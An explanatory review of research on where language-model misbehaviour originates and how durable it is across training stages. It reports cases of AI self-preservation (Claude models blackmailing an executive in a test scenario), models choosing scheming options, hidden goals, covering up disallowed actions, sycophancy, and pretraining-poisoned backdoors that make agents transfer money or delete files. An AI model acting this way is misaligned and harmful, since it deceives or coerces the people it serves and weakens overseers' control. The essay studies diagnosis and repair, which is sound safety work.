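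The gap explanation is fairly well supported. The claim about science fiction goes further, and Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations there. They did not retrain a model without stories about evil AIs to see whether it still blackmailed. Pretraining text also contains plenty of human blackmailers, in thrillers and court reports, and an executive with a secret affair would fit either kind of story. Pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues make it plausible that text about AI affects a model's behavior, but they used much smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which feature of their own stories made them effective. They think the characters' healthy psychology helped, but allow that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work.

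### Two ways to assign the fault

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's short public statement attributed the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Daily AI Bites (2026), Anthropic's post on X added that its post-training "wasn't making it worse" but was not making it better either. The technical post treats science fiction as the likely source of the behavior the model fell back on and inadequate safety training as the reason it fell back at all, but the headlines mostly emphasized the science fiction.

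Anthropic's longer public summary, as Particle News paraphrases it, said both that the tendency came from the pretrained model and that chat-focused training had failed to curb it. But the remark that post-training was not helping is hard to reconcile with the name test, where Sonnet 4 behaved much better as Claude than as anyone else. Safety training had helped somewhat, but not enough.

The summary also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general repair because Anthropic had trained that model on similar scenarios. Later models did not have that training, so their scores are stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues do not treat a score of zero as a guarantee of safety.

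A model that misbehaves may have both learned the behavior from science fiction and had gaps in its safety training. Under the first explanation, the fault lies with novelists and forum users who were not writing for a language model, and under the second, with a developer that gave its model tools before extending the safety training to cover them. The second is also more useful to a developer, who can't change what people have written about AI but can change the safety training.

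The measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed cannot settle whether the developer should have done more, because training that the developer left out produced no updates to subtract. If post-training really had no effect on blackmail, the measure would attribute the tendency entirely to pretraining and none of it to the omission. That is a fair account of what produced the tendency, but judging the developer's choices requires a standard for what safety training should cover, which tracing cannot provide.

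### How much do the later stages change?

In a simpler but larger experiment, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released models, which go through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat a timer. The team also ran 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The scores were very similar throughout.

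The team had not expected this. It concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that fine-tuning is "a high leverage place to intervene". It also warns that the result may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a fault late and cheaply, but the experiment does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, because every model in the comparison had both. The team also did not try different fine-tuning data, so it has not yet shown that changing the data would change these properties. Reinforcement learning changed little here, but it might also repair a fault if someone designed the rewards for that purpose. The team is itself arguing from origin, since it looks for where the properties arise and proposes to intervene there.

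Later training stages moved Olmo 3's values in different directions. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter chat model with 43,960 queries, each of which makes the model favor one of two values, and uses the answers to rank 265 values at every stage. Safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included explicit safety data. They then fell during preference training and changed little during reinforcement learning. Much of this movement reflects a single trait, the model's general readiness to refuse, rather than dozens of values changing independently.

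Suppose the finished model gives a dangerous answer. The base model would probably have given one too, but fine-tuning made such answers less likely, and preference training then made them more likely again. Naming one stage as the origin would leave out most of this history, which is useful for choosing a repair. It shows that the safety data worked and that preference training later weakened its effect, so a developer who only adds more safety data at the same point risks losing the benefit in the same way.

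The study's objection is to tracing a behavior to individual training examples. After preference training, Olmo 3 had learned to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed to be experiencing psychosis. The researchers scored every preference pair for its influence on this behavior, and the highest-scoring pair favored complying over refusing. But the lowest-scoring pair favored refusing, and the scores don't show why pairs like it failed to prevent the behavior. Every behavior has a most influential example, so finding that example doesn't by itself explain the behavior.

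They would rather predict, from the data and the earlier checkpoint, how a model's values will change. Their predictions were better than chance, though they call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Predictions from one percent of a dataset were about as good as predictions from all of it, which suggests that many examples each contributed a little. In such cases, there may be no small batch of bad examples to delete. Deleting traced data can still work, however. Goodfire made harmful answers much rarer by deleting the preference pairs it had traced, without explaining why the opposing pairs had not outweighed them.

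### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of why the stages are hard to separate. To predict text well, a base model has to learn to imitate the people and characters in it, including fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. Each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

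The theory explains some odd results. When researchers fine-tune a model to write insecure code for people who asked for ordinary code, it may start expressing a desire to harm humans, because a character who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code no longer has this effect, because writing it is following instructions. A search of the training data for bad examples would find the same code in both cases and miss what made it harmful, which is that the user hadn't asked for insecure code.

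Marks and colleagues also cite experiments on internal patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or making things up. Training data, a system prompt or a few examples in the conversation can all strengthen or weaken these patterns. This is perhaps the best theoretical support for disregarding origin. If preference training and the system prompt line "Be encouraging" both make a writing assistant flatter people by strengthening the same pattern, a developer can monitor that pattern regardless of the cause, though the two cases would still need different repairs.

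But Marks and colleagues draw conclusions about origins too. In one test, someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training taught the model that goal. They also recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the pretraining text or to a separate midtraining stage. They chose this remedy partly because of where they think bad models of AI behavior come from.

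In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic researchers taught models the content of the document that describes how they should behave, which improved how the models generalized from later alignment training. The effect of alignment examples can therefore depend on what the model learned before it saw them.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public page on the theory, raises two doubts about it. Post-training might also give a model goals beyond those of any character it plays, and the theory might describe models less well as post-training grows longer. Either would make origin more important. Developers could look for a trait borrowed from a familiar character by studying the text that character came from, but that text would not help them find a goal the model had learned from scratch in reinforcement learning.

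### What the diagnosis was good for

The blackmail case is the best example of repairs made late in training to a tendency that arose early, but the people who made them began by looking for the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say their standard process is now to guess at the root cause and test the guess, for instance by training with and without a suspect environment. They then try solutions and check them on a test that doesn't resemble the training.

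Based on their diagnosis, Kutasov and colleagues added ethical advice and good stories to the model's training. If a bad reward had caused the behavior, they would first have needed to find and remove it, as OpenAI did with the reward for goblins. They say explicitly that their methods are no substitute for this, and they do not believe that the advice and stories would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. How likely a remedy is to work can therefore depend on where the behavior came from.

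It is less clear how much the diagnosis helped. It explains why the researchers tried stories about AIs and put tools into chat exercises. But their most efficient repair, the ethical advice, came at least as much from trying many datasets and keeping what scored well as from the diagnosis. They also needed only a rough diagnosis. They had to know that safety training had left a gap, but they could repair it without knowing whether the model had learned to blackmail from science fiction or from crime novels.

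Anthropic has since made finding the root causes of unwanted behavior one of the main tasks of its interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a growing need for this work after Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Diagnosis matters because repairs do not reliably generalize. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations far from its training, so a good test score does not rule out the behavior elsewhere. A diagnosis helps a developer decide where to look. For the Claude 4 models, the places to check were any situations where the model had tools or went by another name.

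## Does the stage predict how well a behavior survives later training?

A model's training usually continues after someone finds a fault in it. The developer improves its coding or reasoning, and customers fine-tune it for their own work. Most of this training has nothing to do with the fault. People who want the stage of origin to guide the response expect a fault caused by the prompt to end when the prompt is removed, and one from fine-tuning to fade as other training follows. They expect a fault from pretraining to last, because pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data.

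The part about prompts is true almost by definition, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. The exception is when a developer trains on answers the model wrote under the prompt, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. The other two parts have to be tested with experiments.

### Pretraining text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim about pretraining. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model's data included whatever discussion of AI the web contains, and the researchers filtered most of that discussion out for a second model. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices to the ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs chose well in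 one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test used 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

On scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the baseline model picked the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Filtering lowered this rate to 31 percent, documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent, and documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent. The documents about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate from 40 percent to 6 percent on 1,503 scenarios that no document covered, so the model had not just memorized answers.

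All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. Under a system prompt asking for a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, the baseline model still picked the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the good documents. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, but most of it remained, which is good evidence that an effect of pretraining can outlast ordinary post-training.

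It doesn't show that earlier effects last longer, and other results from the same experiment suggest that they may not. Tice and colleagues trained further versions that got the synthetic documents late, either only in midtraining (the last 9 percent of base training) or only in a short extra run at the very end. These models saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt in place after post-training:

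| Timing of the synthetic documents | Good AIs, base model | Good AIs, after post-training | Bad AIs, base model | Bad AIs, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 45% | 34% | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout base training | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Extra run at the end | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

In the columns for bad AIs, the model that read about badly behaved AIs from the beginning, and read the most about them, ended at 21 percent, which is better than the baseline model that never saw those documents. The models that read them only at the end finished worse than the baseline. This is surprising because the order would be reversed if the effects of early training simply lasted longer.

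Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They did not test this, and they had the resources for only one training run per condition, so chance may account for some of the pattern. They also can't explain why the model trained on bad documents throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, when the proportion of those documents had not changed.

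With good documents, late training gave most of the benefit. Under the same prompt, midtraining alone produced about four-fifths of the final improvement, and the short extra run produced nearly all of it. Midtraining helped less without a system prompt. The model that saw good documents only in midtraining then ended at 24 percent, about halfway between the baseline's 35 percent and the 13 percent of the model that saw them throughout. The extra run still did well, at 15 percent.

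The post-training in this experiment was also a fairly weak test of whether the behavior would survive. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which wasn't trained on the synthetic documents, picked the misaligned option only 8 percent of the time under the same prompt. Its training differed in many other ways, but evidently a developer can reach a low rate without special pretraining documents.

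Not every effect of the good documents lasted, either. They lowered the base model's scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism on a personality questionnaire, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on those traits.

The researchers then trained the finished models further in two ways. The first used harmless data, 1.86 million conversations (hundreds of millions of tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The second used narrow, harmful data, which was either bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Every model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. The model trained on the good documents did no better than the rest, even though its good behavior had survived the harmless training. After the financial training,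 for example, it recommended "absolute censorship" when someone asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

### The form of the data

Whether a behavior learned in pretraining survives later training can also depend on how the pretraining text presents it. The clearest evidence comes from work on a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action in the pretraining data of small models, then trained the models as agents on clean data. They compared two forms of document that taught the same action.

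In models with 4 billion parameters, one form left a backdoor that worked on 92.7 percent of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, while the other left one that worked on 3.2 percent. These figures count a prompt as a success if the model took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries. On a single try, the rates were 50.9 percent and 0.1 percent. The stage, the share of planted text and the later training were the same for both forms, so the stage cannot explain the difference.

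The backdoor also worked more often in larger models. With the more durable form, it worked on 13.1 percent of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion, though three runs at the middle size ranged from 24 to 84 percent. The type of trigger also mattered, since a different one worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts with the same form of document and the largest model.

"Survival" is a slightly misleading word here, because the more durable backdoor worked more often after later training. At the end of pretraining, it worked on an average of 30 percent of prompts in the largest models, and on barely 1 percent in one of the three runs. It reached 92 percent only after clean supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the chat format, which the base model had not yet learned. Post-training brought out a behavior it had not introduced, so a developer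 who tested only the base model could have missed it.

Hu and colleagues did not also plant the action during fine-tuning, so their results can't show that it survives better when planted in pretraining. They studied only one fixed action, and nobody knows whether a more flexible behavior would last as well. The later training also didn't try to remove the backdoor, so the results don't show how hard it would be to remove.

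The form of the training documents also affected Tice and colleagues' results. Their successful documents mostly read like short articles about what an AI did in a given situation. When they used fiction with admirable AI characters in midtraining, the base models improved much less. Much of the fiction was plot and scenery, and its situations were less like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues got good results when they trained a Claude model on stories, so fiction may require a more capable model or better stories.

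### What a base model passes on

Comparing existing base models takes less compute than pretraining new ones. Itzhak and colleagues compared cognitive biases in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, a swap they call cross-tuning. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of short tasks.

The models' bias scores depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data, but not by much. Itzhak and colleagues found that the scores of models with the same base were 1.18 units apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. When they grouped the models by fine-tuning data, the distances were 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by other people also grouped by base. This makes the finding more believable, though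 "base model" here covers everything that differs between two models before fine-tuning, including their architecture.

One of the individual scores measures belief bias, the tendency to let the believability of a conclusion affect a judgment about logic. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. Fine-tuning moved T5 to 0.50 and OLMo to −0.32, and after the swap most versions of each model still leaned in its original direction. So pretraining influenced which way fine-tuning would move the models, even though it had not given them a visible bias.

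Reward models show a similar inheritance. They are language models that developers retrain to score answers and often use as graders in reinforcement learning. The scores are meant to reflect human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Both scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

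Among ten leading reward models, those that started from Llama ranked words about success and ability higher, while those that started from Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the probabilities they gave to such words, so the difference goes back at least to pretraining.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then levelled off. More data helped, and about 100,000 preference pairs were enough to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, but they did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Another group's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method was designed to preserve some of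 the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

These results support the claim that pretraining leaves durable traces, and show that their durability depends on the amount of later data, the training method and the pair of models. A leaning in a reward model can also spread to other models, because any model trained on the reward model's scores learns to produce what scores highly. A value that one model acquired in pretraining can therefore enter another model during post-training.

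### A fine-tuned habit that lasted

Sycophancy is a problem for the claim that fine-tuned behavior fades. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly. The cue might be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or a wrong answer that the model had supposedly already given. They counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

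Base models from four of five families almost never switched. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times across the whole test, while the finished version switched about 5,950 times. For OLMo 2, the researchers could also check the stages in between. The base model switched on 5.3 percent of the questions it knew, and this rose to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

The habit that arrived with supervised fine-tuning persisted through preference training and reinforcement learning. The finished OLMo 2 switched about 7,150 times, compared with 280 for its base model. The internal pattern that separates giving in from holding firm also looked much the same after supervised fine-tuning as in the finished model. The later stages may have reinforced the habit, since raters often like agreement. The checkpoints come from only one model's training, and the test didn't let models reason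 before answering. A small pilot by the same researchers suggests that the internal pattern is different when models do reason.

The fifth family, Qwen 2.5, was an exception because its base model switched 5,580 times, more often than the finished version. Qwen's developers had used earlier finished models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. A habit from one model's post-training may therefore have entered the next model's pretraining, much as the goblins got into OpenAI's fine-tuning data. Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If this explanation is right, the habit came from pretraining in one sense and from post-training in another, and knowing the stage would be little help in predicting how long the habit will last.

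The findings of Gupta and colleagues are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who trace biases mainly to pretraining. Gupta and colleagues examine when a bias becomes visible, while Itzhak and colleagues examine which factor best explains the differences between finished models. A bias can become visible during fine-tuning and still take a different form in each base model.

### Do models spring back?

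Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining also affects a model in a way that shows only under further training, which they call elasticity. They expect a pretrained model to resist alignment, and an aligned model to move back toward its pretrained behavior when it is fine-tuned against its alignment. They expect this rebound to be faster the more thoroughly the model was aligned.

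Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. A model of limited size can't encode everything well, so it does best overall by fitting the largest dataset closely. Now suppose that a model has learned from a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and a developer adds a little new data. The model's fit to both older datasets gets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that the loss is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

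size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same value for every dataset

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data during later training about 10,000 times as fast as it loses its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

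The derivation of elasticity treats the model as compressing all the data at once, so it ignores the order of training. If it is right, the effects of pretraining last because it uses so much data, not because it comes first, and those of a very large post-training run should last too. This undermines the stage as a predictor, although people usually cite elasticity to support it. The derivation also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical weakness.

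To test for rebound, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but got worse faster in the second round, before the decline leveled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

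In this test, the later examples taught the opposite behavior, so a model that gives unsafe answers after training on unsafe answers may have learned them from those examples rather than returned to its earlier behavior. Training on harmless data is a better test of whether a model reverts on its own. Tice and colleagues looked for this elasticity in their run on programming and quizzes and found none, although that run used far more data than the reversals by Ji and colleagues.

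Other later work qualifies the claim. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models that learned to write positive reviews and then, after reverse training, scored no better than they had before the original fine-tuning. They still gave a higher probability to the original fine-tuning data than the base model did. The difference generally grew with the length of the original fine-tuning, and those models also relearned the behavior faster.

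*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that some fine-tuning examples cause more reversion than others, and that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would have predicted cause the most. Two fine-tuning sets of the same size could therefore cause quite different amounts of reversion in the same model.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with a rule based on training stage. Models learned certain motivations from 190 million tokens of midtraining documents, but fine-tuning with competing motivations overrode them using only 45,000 tokens, less than 1/4,000 as many. Midtraining helped when the post-training data fully specified the desired behavior. It helped much less when that data was ambiguous or when the documents only described a behavior without giving examples.

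### Better predictors than the stage

Differences between base models often outlast ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer choosing a base model should expect some of its leanings to remain. But the evidence doesn't show that behaviors last longer the earlier they begin. Sycophancy that appeared during OLMo 2's fine-tuning lasted through the rest of its training, while most of the personality differences that Tice and colleagues created in pretraining did not survive post-training.

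The content of the later training is a better guide than the stage a behavior came from. A behavior tends to survive training that neither rewards nor punishes it, whatever stage it came from, but a small amount of training that directly targets or otherwise bears on it can change it. It is hard to know which training is relevant. For example, few people would guess that training a model on advice about extreme sports affects what it says about governing the world.

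The length of the later training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o and 12 open models, including models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code. One model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after 40 training steps, but at step 8 it had already learned the task and was still aligned. Where learning the task and becoming misaligned overlapped more, stopping after 75 to 87 percent of the progress on the task still kept the model aligned. A model's original good behavior can therefore survive the early part of a fine-tuning run and disappear later in the same run.

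Instead of relying on general predictors, a developer can test whether a known behavior survives by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the data it plans to use, saving checkpoints along the way and running the same test on each. This takes far less work than tracing the behavior to its origin, and the results reflect the effects of the model's size and the form of the original data even if nobody knows what those effects are.

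Such a test works only if it elicits the behavior. The models that Hu and colleagues trained performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and after post-training they almost never took the harmful action without the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test every checkpoint and wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the behavior.

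## Does the stage predict how hard a behavior is to remove?

People who think the response to a behavior should depend on the stage it came from also expect behaviors from earlier stages to be harder to remove deliberately. On this view, a fault from pretraining stays until someone pretrains the model again.

The stage predicts how hard it is to remove a behavior's original cause. But most remedies counteract the cause without removing it, and the effort they take depends on factors other than the stage.

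### The available remedies

Besides editing the prompt or fine-tuning the model again, a developer can roll back to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared. This discards everything else the model has learned since, but the loss can be small. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, early stopping kept over 90 percent of the performance on the task. Rolling back doesn't help with a behavior from early pretraining, because the earlier checkpoint would be an unfinished base model.

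Unlearning is training that aims to remove one thing a model knows or does without changing the rest. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues used it to remove backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). The slowest remedy is to filter the training text and train a new model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text on topics related to biological weapons.

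| Remedy | Time and cost | Who can do it | Suppresses or erases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the prompt | Minutes, with no training | Whoever writes the system prompt | Suppresses a trained behavior; ends one that the prompt alone caused |
| Roll back | About a day for GPT-4o, plus the loss of later improvements | Anyone who kept the earlier weights, usually the developer | Erases what the model learned after the checkpoint and nothing before it |
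| Fine-tune again | 30 minutes on one processor per attempt for Chen and colleagues; about 2 days for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, and customers if the developer sells fine-tuning | Usually suppresses |
| Unlearn | 20 training steps on about 84 million tokens for Bouger and colleagues | Anyone with the weights who can specify the target | Mostly suppresses |
| Filter and retrain | Under 1 percent extra computation for the filter, then all the training again (about 56 days for the larger Olmo 3) | Only a developer with the data and the computers | Keeps the new model from learning filtered knowledge; less reliable for dispositions |

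### How a behavior comes back

A developer who fine-tunes a behavior away and then gets clean test results may have changed very little inside the model. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used artificial tasks with rules they had defined and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities a model already had. The model usually learned a "wrapper", a small change on top of those abilities that made them appear lost. Further fine-tuning on a task where a hidden ability was useful brought it back after only a few training steps.

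Later work on unlearning mostly supports this. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which unlearning proved about as fragile as ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mainly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. After one common method, small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tries a more drastic method, which makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field. A little further fine-tuning still restored some harmful abilities, so the researchers conclude that their method suppresses these abilities without fully erasing them.

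A behavior can also return without further training if a prompt resembles the data that taught it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. When a user wrote "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", the model never gave a harmful answer. When the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful. The misbehavior remained, but the harmless recipes had taught the model to limit it to conversations about fish and the sea, which a standard test would not cover.

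A better test of erasure is to measure how much training it takes to bring the behavior back. If a treated model relearns the behavior much faster than a model that never learned it, the treatment did not fully erase it.

### Knowledge the model never had

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford used this kind of test to compare filtering pretraining data with adding safeguards later. Like Tice and colleagues, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining text, while gentler versions used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones.

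For comparison, the researchers added a safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text while preserving its processing of everything else. They also tried a version strengthened with adversarial training.

The test was a public multiple-choice benchmark, minus the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the harder of two formats, where a model rates each answer separately, the unfiltered model got 36 percent right. The strictly filtered model got 24 percent, about the same as guessing. Scores for general knowledge barely changed.

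At this point, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless, unrelated text, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

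This is the best evidence for choosing a remedy by stage. If a model learned dangerous facts in pretraining, later training can hide them, but keeping them out of the pretraining text works much better. However, the models were weak by current standards, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. It is less than a thousandth of what each model had already been trained on.

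Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies in size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with a leading unlearning method in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, restoring the targeted knowledge took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text after filtering whole documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after filtering individual tokens. The gap between filtering and unlearning grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

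Developers may be able to do more in pretraining than filter the data. In *DETER* (2026), researchers interleaved pretraining with training that suppressed learning about a subject. This more than doubled the fine-tuning needed to teach the models that subject, compared with either filtering alone or unlearning afterward. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead steers knowledge of a subject into a known part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part later. Restoring the knowledge then took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering. So a developer can thoroughly remove knowledge that a model has already learned, but only by preparing for the removal before pretraining begins.

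Filtering pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using what it reads at runtime. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models could use it. Circuit breaking made that harder, so the two safeguards complement each other.

### Dispositions are different

A filter that works on knowledge may do little about a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. Knowing how a virus spreads requires particular facts, which appear in a small share of documents. But a model can flatter someone if it can write a compliment, and compliments are common in ordinary text.

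Researchers on two projects filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. The researchers proposed that a model has to understand harmful behavior in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues, who looked at both projects, think this may be true for dispositions, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not for precise knowledge. They also tested one project's models and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against later fine-tuning.

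The pattern is reversed for adding text to the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in documents with false information about the dangerous topics. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. Tice and colleagues, who studied a disposition, found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked much better than filtering out discussion of AI.

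The two projects used different tests, so their results suggest this pattern but can't be compared directly. Still, a developer who knows only that a fault came from pretraining can't tell whether to remove text or add some, because that depends on whether the fault is something the model knows or something it tends to do. The strongest results for pretraining remedies concern knowledge, and they may not apply to tendencies such as flattery or deception.

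### Backdoors from early and late training

Backdoors make the stages easier to compare because researchers know when each backdoor entered the model. Bouger and colleagues studied eight backdoors in six open models. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. One made the model continue in French, another made it write in capitals, and a third made it produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB".

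The researchers planted most of these backdoors through continued pretraining, a short extra run on web text. But Gaperon's developers had planted the French and German backdoors in two of their models during the original pretraining.

To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on web text. They inserted the trigger into 1 percent of the samples and left the normal text after it, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The backdoors still worked after a control run on the same kind of text without triggers.

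The same procedure worked on backdoors from both stages. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor disabled the other and weakened a backdoor from continued pretraining that made the model write in lowercase. Removing the lowercase backdoor also weakened the French and German ones.

A behavior planted in pretraining therefore doesn't always need a repair on the scale of pretraining. But the experiment can't show whether behaviors from one stage are harder to remove than behaviors from the other, because the researchers always used 20 steps and didn't look for the smallest number that would work. Both pretraining backdoors also changed the language of the output, so the effect of the stage can't be separated from the effect of the type of behavior.

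The type of backdoor clearly mattered. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after other kinds were removed. The similar triggers may also explain some of the carryover between backdoors, since a model could learn to ignore any odd sequence of three words.

Backdoors are harder to remove when the defender doesn't know any of the triggers. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied this case in agents built on Qwen3-8B. A mention of Reykjavik, for example, might cause an agent to transfer money or delete a file. These backdoors came from fine-tuning, which is usually expected to make them easier to remove.

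The defender in these experiments plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in the hope of overwriting the first. The defender then trains the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appears. Planting the second backdoor had four possible effects on the original one, with these frequencies across 115 experiments:

- **Erasure (about 56 percent):** the original backdoor stopped working.
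- **Rerouting (19 percent):** the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.
- **Persistence (15 percent):** the original backdoor still worked.
- **Partial survival (10 percent):** the original backdoor worked some of the time.

Unlearning the second backdoor also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived its planting. Afterward, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors were harder to remove from agents that had several. When the researchers had installed two to four together, planting another erased only about 36 percent of them.

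Huang and colleagues call a backdoor erased when the harmful action stops, a weaker standard than removing whatever produced that action. In some runs, they trained the agent to recognize the second trigger but not act on it. The agent stopped taking the harmful action but still recognized the trigger every time. They also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one repaired model.

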